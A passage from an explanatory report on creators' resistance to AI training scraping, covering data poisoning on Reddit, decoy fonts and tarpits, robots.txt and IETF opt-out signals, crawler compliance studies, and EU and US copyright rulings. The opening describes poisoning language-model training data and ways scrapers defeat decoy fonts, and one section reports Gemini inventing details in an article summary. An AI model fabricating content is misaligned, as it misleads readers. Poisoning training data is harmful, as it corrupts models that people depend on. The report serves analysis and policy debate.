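Some developers seem willing to accept some poisoned text. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that Reddit remains valuable to developers for its grammar, vocabulary and jargon, even with one group posting falsehoods. He also compared poisoning to brands planting flattering material for chatbots to find. 404 Media has reported that Reddit moderators and Wikipedia editors are struggling with a flood of such promotion. AI companies have to deal with this marketing spam whether or not anyone is protesting, and the filters they build against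 it will probably catch some of the protesters' work too.

Reddit told AdNews that its recent improvements block 23 million views of spam a day and have caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments. It doesn't target PoisonAI's posts because it considers them satire.

ShieldFont depends on scrapers continuing to copy stored text. A scraper that takes a screenshot of the rendered page and runs character recognition on it recovers the real words. This takes more computing than copying text, which might discourage someone collecting billions of pages, but it is routine for documents. The Olmo 3 team already converts academic PDFs to text from images of their pages. A scraper may also be able to recover the words with less computing by using the font file, which the site sends to every visitor and which has to contain the rules that turn decoys into real words. ShieldFont works best while few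 sites use it and nobody has written the extra code to get around it.

Wilkowski (2026), a Polish writer on digital culture, doubts in *AI poisoning* that any of this is effective resistance, whatever its merits as civil disobedience. Attacks on particular systems reach few people, and the company then updates its defences. He argues that an attack would matter only if it made AI useless for at least some important purposes. Nobody has shown publicly that any of these methods has done so through training. They may still raise developers' costs a little, and a trap that identifies a disguised crawler is useful to a site owner even if no model gets worse.

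### Who else gets caught

Blind readers have the most to lose from decoy text. A screen reader works from the stored text, so it reads ShieldFont's decoys aloud. An earlier font, Fonte Mutante, raised the same problem in 2015. On a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, Hall quoted a message saying that a scraper could get past the font with only some extra code, while people using screen readers could not read the text at all. Tyers agreed in the same discussion that VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, read the text as junk.

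ShieldFont includes an experimental feature that gives screen readers the real text. A scraper can collect whatever a page provides for a screen reader, so making the text accessible also exposes it to scraping. Illustrators face a similar dilemma with alt-text. A site owner could require a log-in for the accessible version, but then blind readers would have to log in when nobody else does.

A site that uses decoys can also lose readers. Search engines rely largely on stored text, so they may list the page under the wrong words or not at all. Readers would probably also have trouble copying a passage, searching within the page or using a translation program. Tarpits carry a similar risk. Nepenthes treats all crawlers alike, and its developer warns that a site using it may disappear from search results.

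Small sites often set traps because crawlers are already overloading them. In a June 2026 article on Techdirt, Tori Noble acknowledges that AI bots can slow sites down or take them offline, and that some owners can't afford to upgrade. A tarpit on the owner's server may add to the load, since it gives crawlers endless pages to request. AI Labyrinth avoids this problem by running on Cloudflare's machines, but it makes the site more dependent on Cloudflare.

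False information published for crawlers also reaches people outside the dispute. A cookie recipe in place of a frame rate is harmless because anyone can see the mistake, but a slightly wrong frame rate could lead someone to buy the wrong graphics card, and faulty code could end up in a program that somebody depends on. NPR found that Google users can't turn off AI summaries, so they can't avoid this risk by declining to use AI. PoisonAI's best-known success embarrassed DuckDuckGo, one of the few search companies that let users opt out. Dellinger notes that DuckDuckGo had been attracting people who wanted a search engine without AI.

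Noble worries more that sites will block all automated visitors, including those that archive the web, check it for security flaws or gather evidence for journalists. Tarpits add to this danger if they catch every program that follows links. Site owners can reduce the danger by disallowing the trap's address in robots.txt, so that the trap catches only crawlers that ignore the file.

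## Opt-out signals and crawler blocking

Traps and poison act on crawlers that have already arrived. Many site owners would be satisfied if crawlers stayed away, or if their operators didn't train on what they collect. An owner can state either preference in machine-readable form, or set her server to block the crawlers.

### How to read a robots.txt file

Site owners have used robots.txt since 1994, at first mainly to stop crawlers from overloading their servers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main body that sets technical standards for the internet, published formal rules for the file in September 2022. An illustrator's version might look like this:

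```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first two lines name OpenAI's training crawler and Common Crawl's crawler. In the third, the illustrator asks both not to fetch any path that begins with a slash, which covers her whole site. The asterisk stands for every crawler without its own group, and those may fetch anything except her drafts folder. A crawler follows only the group that fits it best, so OpenAI's search bot, which she hasn't named, falls under the asterisk and can still collect her portfolio.

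Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a proposal that an Anthropic engineer submitted to the IETF on 30 October 2026, introduces the name `__usage_ai-training`, which stands for a purpose rather than a particular crawler. The rule with the longest matching path applies, so an illustrator can permit training on her press kit and refuse it everywhere else. As Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, the asterisk never covers this name. A site that uses the asterisk to turn away every crawler has therefore not expressed the shared training preference.

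A robots.txt file does not prevent downloads, and a US judge in Ziff Davis's suit against OpenAI declined to treat it as a technological protection measure.

### One photograph on three sites

A site's robots.txt file applies only to that site, so it doesn't cover copies of a work posted elsewhere. Suppose a photographer posts a picture on her own site. Someone copies the file unchanged to a hobby forum, and someone else uploads it to a social network that recompresses pictures and strips their metadata. Her robots.txt file covers neither copy, and the social network's copy also loses any opt-out stored in the metadata.

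On her own site, the photographer could also use TDMRep, a protocol that a World Wide Web Consortium community group designed for the EU's rules on text and data mining. She marks her rights as reserved in a file on the server, in the header sent with each page, or in the page's code, and she can link to her licence terms. Unlike robots.txt, which governs fetching, TDMRep concerns how the material is used afterwards.

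Other signals are stored inside the file. Photographers have long used IPTC metadata, a standard set of text fields, for captions and credits. Since 2023 the standard has included a field for prohibiting data mining or AI training. C2PA, a system for documenting where a file came from, attaches a cryptographically signed record. An extension from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) lets creators state in that record whether they allow data mining, AI training, generative AI training and use as input to a model. The signature makes tampering detectable, but anyone can delete the whole record.

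An opt-out registry is a central list that trainers check before they use a work. An entry can be a web address or a fingerprint, which is a short code computed from an image's appearance that changes little when somebody resizes or compresses the image.

| The photographer's signal | Her own site | Forum (file unchanged) | Social network (file recompressed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt or TDMRep | Applies | Absent | Absent |
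| IPTC metadata | Applies | Applies | Lost |
| C2PA record with CAWG extension | Applies | Applies | Lost, unless a watermark leads back to it |
| Registry entry by web address | Applies | Absent | Absent |
| Registry entry by fingerprint | Applies | Applies | Probably applies |

The forum and the network have robots.txt files too, but those express the wishes of the companies or hobbyists who run the services. If the forum allows training and the metadata forbids it, a trainer has to choose which to follow. In the IETF draft *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, Keller and Thomson (2026) propose that the most restrictive preference should normally apply. They also acknowledge that a trainer will only notice signals that its software can read.

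Developers have practical reasons to prefer robots.txt to labels embedded in files. A crawler can read one short file to learn the owner's position on a whole site before downloading anything else, but it has to download and open a picture to find a label inside. Text copied from a web page carries no label. An unsigned label may have been added by someone with no rights in the picture, and a developer who discards the labelled copy may keep an identical one that has lost its label.

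The argument that checking for opt-out labels takes too much computing is weak for images, because trainers already open every file. Reading a text field takes far less computing than the filters that the MONET team ran on every picture. False labels also matter little, since a trainer who wrongly excludes one picture loses almost nothing. The computing argument is stronger for text and for older datasets whose builders threw the metadata away.

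Creators object to relying on robots.txt alone because the person who made a work often doesn't run the site that shows it. A news photographer may have pictures on hundreds of newspapers' sites, and each newspaper decides whether to block crawlers. An illustrator on a shared platform can't opt out separately from other artists unless the platform writes a rule for each of them. File-level signals would fix both problems wherever the file stays intact. Only a fingerprint or a watermark is likely to work on a copy posted to a social network, and only if trainers check for it.

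Few owners use the alternatives. The art platform DeviantArt proposed a "noai" tag that a site can put in a page's code. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) found it on only 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites. Such low use gives developers little reason to support the tag, and without their support owners have little reason to adopt it.

Some platforms and developers offer a setting or a form instead. In 2025, Meta gave Europeans a form for objecting to training on their public posts. OpenAI's form required artists to submit a separate copy of each image, which is impractical for someone with thousands. In May 2024, OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool for owners to record their choices, but did not release it by 2025 as planned. A form binds only the company that wrote it, and the person filling it in has to know that the company has her work.

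### The dispute over search

According to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026), the IETF set up its AI Preferences working group almost two years ago, partly in response to the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code's signatories, who include most of the largest American and European developers, commit to following machine-readable preferences, and the working group's job is to agree on what those preferences mean.

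The September 2026 draft by Keller and Thomson has three categories:

- **AI Training** (`train-ai`) means using a work to change the parameters of a generative model.
- **AI Use** (`ai-use`) means giving a work to a generative model as input when the user didn't supply it directly. This covers retrieval.
- **Search** (`search`) means using a work in an application that mainly directs people to the original. The result has to include a link, and any excerpt has to help people judge whether the page is relevant. Generated summaries don't count.

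A newspaper that wants visitors from search engines but doesn't want chatbots to use its articles in answers could publish `train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y`. If it left out `ai-use`, its preference on retrieval would be "unknown", and the draft sets no default for that case. The training category excludes models used only for non-generative tasks, so a company could train a face recogniser on pictures marked `train-ai=n` without going against the stated preference.

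Search has been much harder to define than training. Sites most often ask to appear in search results and nowhere else, according to *aipref update*, an account from inside the working group. But search engines use trained models to rank pages, and search companies told the group they couldn't guarantee a proper ranking for a page if its owner excluded it from all training. An early definition of search covered only the parts of a product that direct users to a page. Critics asked whether a link was enough to "direct" anyone, and whether a company could separate those parts from the rest.

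Microsoft suggested regulating what the system displays rather than what happens inside it. At a meeting in Zürich in October 2025, the group moved from categories based on inputs to categories based on outputs, according to Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2026). The current draft keeps much of this idea. A site that allows search also allows companies to train models for search, provided that they use those models only to produce links and excerpts.

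That would let a newspaper keep its search ranking without having its articles used in AI summaries, which many publishers want. Search companies have less reason to like it, because they increasingly present links and generated answers as one product. Readers can still easily tell a list of links from a written answer, and publishers' income depends on that difference. Some participants argue that the two can no longer be meaningfully separated, which is partly true of the technology.

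The IETF group failed to reach consensus in an earlier attempt to finish the drafts, and its chairs cut contested terms so that a minimal version could pass, according to notes on the group's site. IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page gave August 2026 as the target for both the vocabulary and a companion draft on attaching preferences to web content. The September vocabulary still carried a warning that it didn't reflect the group's consensus, and there was no approved standard at the start of December 2026.

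### Four companies adopt a signal

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for Kelley's training signal, which borrows the draft vocabulary's definition of training but has no formal standing at the IETF. Cooper thinks it may become the de facto standard anyway, because Google and Microsoft control almost all of web search.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Microsoft will honour the signal from 1 February 2027 and Google plans to in early 2027, while OpenAI and Anthropic have given no date. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the effort as voluntary and says the company's existing crawler controls remain in place.

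The same three lines will have different effects at different companies. Google will also treat them as a refusal to let Gemini fetch pages for its answers, so a site that objects only to training will lose citations in those answers. Microsoft is offering a separate control for retrieval. It recommended the NOARCHIVE and NOCACHE tags as AI opt-outs in *Announcing new options for webmasters to control usage of their content* in 2023, but will stop treating them that way on 1 March 2027. A small publisher that added a tag then and hasn't thought about it since will lose its protection.

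Publishers' representatives have criticized the draft. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition that works on publishers' standards, objects that the companies backed it before the IETF had reviewed it, and that the draft treats training as permitted until an owner refuses. Paul Bannister of Raptive, an advertising company for independent publishers, calls the signal "window dressing" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*). He notes that the companies haven't promised to stop buying material from other scrapers or using Common Crawl. Meta hasn't committed to the signal. Cooper adds that the draft doesn't cover search, although the search companies could easily have offered "search: yes; AI training: no" in the same announcement.

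The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, approaches opt-outs from the opposite side. It has long argued that copying works to train models is usually fair use, so it has reason to resist any standard that lets owners block lawful uses. It also worries about archives and research, a concern that Tori Noble, one of its lawyers, raised on Techdirt.

Keller and Thomson answer part of this objection by saying that preferences don't override exceptions to copyright. Group members have discussed accessibility, research and archiving as reasons to disregard a preference. Allowing such exceptions makes things worse for creators, because the company that wants the work also judges whether the reason is good enough.

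Owners also cannot easily check whether companies follow their preferences about training. A site's logs show when GPTBot fetches a page that robots.txt disallows, but not whether a company that legitimately fetched a page for search then trained on it. *aipref update* concludes that preference signals require more trust than robots.txt does.

### Do crawlers obey?

Owners began restricting AI crawlers in large numbers in 2023. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains that supply three widely used training datasets. Within a year, robots.txt restrictions grew to cover more than 5% of all text in C4, a dataset drawn from Common Crawl, and more than 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4. But C4 comes from a 2019 crawl, so the restrictions did not affect existing copies or models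 already trained on them.

Liu and colleagues followed 51,605 consistently popular sites from October 2022 to October 2024. More than 10% explicitly disallowed AI crawlers, most of them soon after companies announced the crawlers' names. A few later removed the restrictions, probably because they had signed licensing deals.

Individual artists are in a much weaker position. The same team surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Many wanted to use it once they understood it, but they often lacked the technical means, and most didn't trust AI companies to comply. Ben Zhao and Shawn Shan, who developed Glaze, helped conduct the study, and artists who answer a survey from that group may be unusually worried about AI. That could explain some of the distrust, but hardly the unfamiliarity with robots.txt, since worried artists should know more about it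 than others.

Liu and colleagues tested compliance by publishing restrictions on their own sites and recording which AI crawlers broke them. Of the eight crawlers they could judge, seven obeyed, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, and only ByteDance's Bytespider did not. The seven included ChatGPT-User, but OpenAI no longer promises that this crawler will comply.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, found less compliance across a wider range of bots. They studied 36 university websites for about 40 days in early 2025. On one busy site, they compared how bots responded to three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt, each published for two weeks. On the others, they measured how often bots read the file. Of the 130 bots that gave a recognisable name, those working for search-marketing tools complied most and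 search engines' crawlers were among the worst. AI assistants and training crawlers fell in between. AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. Compliance fell as the rules became stricter, so robots.txt is least reliable for owners who want to refuse access altogether.

The two studies are compatible because Liu and colleagues tested mostly crawlers run by big AI companies, which have reputations to protect, while Kim and colleagues included every bot that identified itself. The Duke University team also recorded little traffic from the best-known training crawlers, with 1,225 visits from GPTBot and 684 from Anthropic's ClaudeBot, out of about 760,000 in total. Some apparent violations came from impostors using a well-behaved bot's name. Neither study provides much evidence about crawlers that pose as ordinary browsers, which owners should worry about most.

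The traffic figures for 2026 come from companies with something to sell. ScalePost, which sells publishers information about their visibility in AI products, tracked more than 50 publisher properties. Over 30 days it counted about a billion requests from crawlers run by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, of which only 0.15% were for robots.txt, as Abu-Fadel reports. That sounds damning, but it works out at:

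$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000{,}000\times 0.0015}{50\times 30}=1{,}000$$

So these crawlers may have read robots.txt up to a thousand times a day on each property. The IETF's rules let a crawler reuse its copy for 24 hours, so on a site with one address, a crawler could comply fully by reading the file just a few times a day. The percentage is low because the crawlers fetch so many pages, and it doesn't show whether those pages were off limits.

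### Turning crawlers away

An owner who doesn't trust crawlers to honour opt-out requests can block them at the network level. The site's server, or a service in front of it such as Cloudflare, checks each visitor's declared name, network address and behaviour, and returns an error or a puzzle to those it rejects. Liu and colleagues found that such services protect better than robots.txt but work from incomplete lists of crawlers.

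Experts differ on how long a disguised crawler can avoid being blocked. *aipref update* argues that even a malicious crawler would struggle to use an address for long before somebody identified and blocked it. Kim and colleagues argue that bots can hide behind VPN services and switch addresses easily. Both are probably right, but about different owners. Cloudflare can notice one address hitting thousands of sites in an hour, while an illustrator with her own server sees only a handful of requests that look like they come from readers. This advantage also gives Cloudflare a commercial interest in making crawlers look alarming, which is worth remembering when the press cites its traffic data.

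Site owners can't block AI training alone when the same crawler also collects pages for search. Google-Extended, an older opt-out name for robots.txt, is like Kelley's signal in that no crawler uses it. When a site opts out through Google-Extended, Googlebot still fetches its pages, but Google promises not to train Gemini on them. The owner has no separate training crawler to block, and blocking Googlebot removes the site from Google Search. Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining Google-Extended* that the opt-out also doesn't cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, the generated answers in Google Search.

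This changed when a regulator intervened. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* reports that the UK's competition authority imposed a binding requirement on Google in June 2026, and that Google began testing an opt-out for those features in Search Console, its dashboard for site owners. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* presents the control as a response to feedback from publishers and regulators.

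### Charging crawlers

In July 2025, Cloudflare began testing pay-per-crawl, which lets sites charge crawlers instead of blocking them. When a crawler requests a page, the server returns a price with the web's long-neglected error code 402, "Payment Required". If the crawler repeats the request and agrees to pay, Cloudflare collects the money for the site. The crawler has to prove its identity with a cryptographic signature, so that nobody can bill their crawling to another company.

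A group of web companies and publishers launched Really Simple Licensing (RSL) in September 2025. The owner adds a line to robots.txt linking to a file of licence terms. The owner can offer the work free, ask for credit, or charge for each crawl or each time a model uses the work in an answer. RSL doesn't enforce payment by itself, so a crawler that ignores robots.txt can avoid paying unless the server also blocks crawlers that don't pay.

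Whether charging crawlers is worth the trouble depends on traffic. A billion monthly requests across 50 properties averages 20 million each. At a tenth of a cent per request, each property would earn $20,000 a month if crawlers paid for everything they now take free, though they would probably take much less. At that rate, an illustrator whose site gets a thousand crawler visits a month would earn a dollar.

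Small owners might do better by selling licences together. In November 2026, Yahoo became the first company to take a licence from the Internet Licensing Collective (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). The collective offers to pay publishers for content used in AI search, which leaves the courts to settle disputes over archives that developers have already trained on.

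## Copyright and privacy law on training without permission

A robots.txt rule or other signal against training is only a request unless the law makes it binding. In the EU, developers may copy a work for training unless its owner objects in the right form. In the United States, an objection has almost no direct effect, because fair use doesn't require the owner's permission. British law already requires permission for commercial training, but only if the copying takes place in the UK, and the largest developers train mostly elsewhere.

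| Jurisdiction | Commercial training without permission | Effect of an owner's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Legal for works the developer can lawfully access | Ends the permission, if the form is suitable |
| United States | Legal if it is fair use, which courts decide case by case | Almost none |
| UK | Illegal if the copying happens in the UK | Not needed |
| Japan | Legal unless it unreasonably harms the owner | Little, though it may help to show harm |

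### The EU exception and its opt-out

Developers copy works to train on them, if only by downloading them, and EU law gives owners control over copying. A commercial developer therefore needs either a licence or an exception. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive contains an exception for text and data mining, meaning any automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. The exception covers only works that the developer can lawfully access, and it stops applying once the owner reserves her rights "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" (quoted in Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The TDM Opt-Out in the EU*, 2025). Owners can't opt out of the separate exception for scientific research in Article 3.

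Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act also requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a copyright policy and to identify and respect reservations. Under the Act's preamble, this duty applies wherever the company trained the model. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also promise to use crawlers that obey robots.txt. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* explains that they also promise to follow other protocols once a standards body or an EU process has settled on them. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, also supervises companies that haven't signed.

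The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. It can't award compensation, so an owner who wants money still has to sue for infringement and show that the developer copied her work despite a valid reservation. The summaries of training content that the Act requires are meant to help owners show this. In them, developers have to name their crawlers, give the dates of collection and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped. That list will probably include a national newspaper but almost certainly not an illustrator's own site. The European Commission only recommends that developers answer owners' questions about particular domains, so the illustrator has to rely on the developer's goodwill.

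### What a machine has to be able to read

German courts have examined the opt-out most closely, in the photographer Robert Kneschke's lawsuit against LAION. Kneschke had a picture on a stock-photo site whose terms of use forbade automated programs. LAION downloaded it in 2021 to test whether the picture matched its description.

Kneschke lost his case against LAION in Hamburg's Regional Court in 2024 because LAION could rely on the research exception, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *To Scrape or Not to Scrape?*. In a remark that did not affect the result, the judges said they were inclined to accept the ban in the site's terms as machine-readable even though it was in ordinary English, depending on what software could do at the time of the download. This went against the prevailing view among lawyers, which favoured robots.txt and metadata, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's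 *Kneschke vs. LAION*.

Hamburg's Higher Regional Court rejected Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) calls this the first substantive ruling on what "machine-readable" means. The court required a reservation to be machine-actionable, meaning that software can find, interpret and act on it without human help. A sentence in the terms of use did not meet this requirement by the standards of 2021.

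Under such a test, the same sentence can gain legal force as software improves. A language model can now read a site's terms and usually tell whether they forbid training, and a developer needs to do this only once per site. LAION had asked for a stricter test, under which software must classify a reservation without any risk of misinterpretation, but few contracts would meet that standard even if lawyers read them. Developers can still fairly object to vague terms, since a ban on "automated programs" could be aimed at training or only at crawlers that overload the server.

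Courts elsewhere have not agreed on a test. According to the law firm Garrigues, a Dutch court leaned towards asking whether software could detect and process the reservation in practice, while a Danish court accepted text in a policy published on a web page. A study for the EU's intellectual property office, described by LexBlog, suggests that the distinction between human-readable and machine-readable text is becoming less clear. Until a higher court settles the matter, relying on terms of use alone is risky. Owners who control the site can avoid that risk by also using robots.txt.

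### Like Company v Google

The EU's Court of Justice could impose a single test across the EU. Its first case on generative AI comes from Hungary, where Like Company runs news sites funded by advertising. In July 2023 one of them reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's Gemini to summarise the article. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, and the fears of local critics, none of which was in the article.

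Like Company accuses Google of training on its articles and reusing them in answers. It relies on the press publishers' right rather than copyright in the articles. This newer EU right covers internet companies' online use of news publications. A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice four questions, two of them about training.

On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the court to leave the training questions unanswered because they are hypothetical (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He sees nothing to support the assumption that Google trained Gemini on these articles. He adds that this right wouldn't cover training anyway, because training isn't an "online use" of a news publication. Advocates General are independent advisers whose opinions the judges often follow but don't have to.

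Szpunar still discusses training, but warns that some of his views on it are provisional. He concludes that training involves copying protected works, but that the exception for text and data mining generally permits it. He bases this conclusion on the exception's text, context and purpose, then checks it against the three-step test, an international limit on copyright exceptions. Under the test, an exception must be confined to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the owner. He finds that training meets all three conditions.

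The wording of the EU's copyright directive favours developers, since pretraining is automated analysis that finds patterns in text. Critics can object more plausibly to what the trained models produce. When the EU adopted the directive in 2019, data mining mostly produced statistics and research findings, whereas a model trained on illustrations can produce pictures that compete with them. The right to object protects an owner from some of this, provided she knew about that right before a developer downloaded her work. Most illustrators probably did not, since most of the artists Liu and colleagues surveyed had never heard of robots.txt.

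Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten*, an AI-assisted article on a German trade site, that Szpunar is fairly generous to owners about how they can object. He names robots.txt as a common way to reserve rights and expressly accepts Google-Extended. A clause in the terms of use can also be enough if current crawlers reliably understand it, which is close to the position in Hamburg. If the court agreed about Google-Extended, owners could reserve their rights against Google without leaving its search results. Szpunar also excludes developers who collect works from obvious pirate sites or get around technical barriers.

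Szpunar spends more of his advice on retrieval. The publishers' right protects the way an article is written, not the facts in it. CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the court's press release, describes two ways a chatbot's copying could infringe. The chatbot may have reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall, or its answer may follow the article's expression so closely that the reader no longer needs the original. Szpunar rejects Google's argument that publishers of free articles implicitly license them to chatbots, but Rijo notes that Szpunar doubts Gemini's answer about dolphins infringes. His doubt seems reasonable, because Gemini made up much of that answer.

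A newspaper has no claim against a chatbot that reaches its page lawfully and reports the facts of a story in different words, even if the answer satisfies every reader and nobody visits the site. A technical block would give the newspaper more protection, because a chatbot that evades one could infringe however it words the answer.

Schrepel (2026), a competition lawyer, criticises the opinion in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*. He counts 34 assumptions about markets, 18 of them without a source, and says no competition authority has found that publishers can bargain, which is the opinion's central assumption. Other scholars worry about a ruling that favours owners too much. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy dominated by large foreign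 companies, without solving the problem of creators' consent or pay.

The judges began deliberating on the day of the opinion, and the court had set no date for a judgment. They may well follow Szpunar's advice to skip the training questions. Two more Hungarian cases on generative AI are pending, according to *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026), a Kluwer Copyright Blog post by João Pedro Quintais, who helped draft the scholars' comment.

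### The Commission's search for a common signal

A court can decide whether a particular opt-out notice was effective in a given year, but it can't draw up a list of formats that every developer has to support. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *LAION Round 2*, whose author co-edits the IETF's draft vocabulary, argues that opt-outs can't work at scale without a shared set of terms. In December 2025 the European Commission was consulting on a list of formats. It held a workshop on 2 June 2026 and published a summary soon afterwards, according to *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026) by CEPIC, a picture-industry association that took part. On 19 October, *Key Issues* (2026) by Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the well-known free licences, still listed "no agreed standard" among the problems.

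The delay affects photographers more than newspapers. Signatories of the code have to respect robots.txt now, but they have promised to support other signals only once those signals are agreed on. A photographer who puts her reservation of rights in a picture's metadata can argue that it meets Article 4, but she can't count on a signatory's crawler to look for it.

A registry could fill part of this gap. A study for the Commission found existing opt-outs fragmented and often ineffective, and concluded that an EU registry of fingerprints could be useful, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*. The study cites the International Standard Content Code as an existing standard for such fingerprints. A developer could check pictures it downloaded years ago against the registry before training on them again, which robots.txt wasn't designed for.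 The proposed registry wouldn't decide who owns a work or sell licences. This is a minor weakness for an owner who only wants to refuse, but an owner who wants to be paid would need another system.

Technology companies would rather the Commission didn't choose the opt-out formats. In *Copyright & AI*, written for an industry association's project, Wham (2026) calls the opt-outs under discussion flawed and wants the Commission to support international standards instead. This would probably mean more waiting, since the IETF had no approved standard.

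The debate in Brussels has moved from how owners should object to training to whether they should have to object at all. In a resolution of 10 March 2026, Parliament judged existing law insufficient and called for more licensing, more transparency and fair pay for owners. The resolution doesn't bind the Commission, which replied that it shared Parliament's aims, was preparing a review of the 2019 directive and would explore whether to change the law. A consultation followed in the autumn. Euronews' *‘Time for action’* (2026) reports that on 17 November, two weeks after Szpunar's opinion, Germany and ten other member states urged the Commission to propose new legislation.

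The exception also has defenders outside the industry. Euroconsumers (2026), a consumer group, asks the Commission not to narrow it and notes that Italy wrote it into its AI law in September 2025. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, finds the opt-out balanced but wants standardised signals so that everyone knows which reservations are valid. He acknowledges that no rule can maximise the benefits to both sides, since easier access to training data means its owners benefit less directly. He suggests protecting creators mainly through claims against what models produce. This would help a novelist whose paragraphs a chatbot repeats, but not an illustrator whose style a model imitates, because copyright doesn't protect style.

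### Fair use in the United States

American copyright law has no exception written for data mining. A developer that copies without permission usually relies on fair use, for which judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the developer used, and the effect on its market. For an illustrator's drawings, the second factor favours her because they are creative. The third may too, because the developer copies them whole, although courts accept this when the purpose requires it. Most of the argument is about the first and fourth factors, under which judges ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original, and whether it harms the owner's sales.

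A copyright owner's refusal has little bearing on whether AI training is fair use. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a music publisher had refused a rap group permission to parody a song, and the Supreme Court said that the refusal didn't count against fair use. By the same logic, a robots.txt file doesn't make a fair use unfair.

Contract law might give a data owner's refusal some force. *Position* (Utsunomiya, Isonuma et al., 2026) cites *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), in which an appeals court enforced the licence on a CD-ROM telephone directory, although copyright may not have protected the listings. But the buyer in that case could read the licence and return the disc, whereas a company can crawl a public page without agreeing to any terms. In 2024 a federal judge also dismissed claims by X, formerly Twitter, against a company that scraped its users' public posts, reasoning that enforcing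 X's terms would create a private copyright system.

Two federal judges in California ruled on training in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. Judge William Alsup found the training highly transformative and compared it to a reader learning to write. He also approved of Anthropic buying and scanning printed books. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to keep as a permanent library. Alsup held that this was not fair use, whatever the company later did with the books, and left damages to a trial.

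The trial never took place. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the top of the range reserved for wilful infringement. The authors' class action came to cover about 482,000 works, so Anthropic faced somewhere between:

$$482{,}000\times \$750\approx \$0.36\text{ billion}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 482{,}000\times \$150{,}000\approx \$72\text{ billion}$$

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, and to destroy the pirated files. It did not have to retrain or delete any model, and the owners gave it no licence for future training. The settlement compensates owners for piracy, so a developer that buys one copy of each book may pay far less, and under Judge Alsup's ruling it can legally train on them.

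The settlement also left out most of the seven million files. Many were duplicates, and owners could claim only for books registered with the US Copyright Office in time. The same rule would hurt an illustrator who never registers her drawings, because she would have to prove an actual loss. For one picture among billions, that loss might be less than her legal fees.

Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days after *Bartz*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta over its Llama models, and he ruled for Meta because they had presented almost no evidence of harm to their sales. But he said other owners might win. He reasoned that a model trained on books can flood the market with competing books, even if none of them copies a sentence, and he expected this "market dilution" to make unlicensed training illegal in many cases.

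The two judges disagree about whether such harm counts. Alsup thought copyright doesn't protect authors from this kind of competition, any more than it lets them object when schools teach children to write well. Chhabria answered that a schoolchild can't produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time. Alsup's view fits the usual rule that anyone may compete with an author by writing something new. But the fourth factor concerns the effect of the copying itself, and a model couldn't compete on this scale without having copied the books. If Chhabria is right, evidence of lost work will decide cases. Illustrators such as Mignon Zakuga, who saw clients leave her waiting list for generated images, may have better evidence than most novelists.

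Both judges also rejected the argument that developers owe damages for the licence fees they didn't pay. They considered it circular, because a fee is due only if the use isn't fair. Owners now point to a growing trade in training licences, as the Copyright Alliance did in its brief against OpenAI, but more deals alone don't make the argument less circular.

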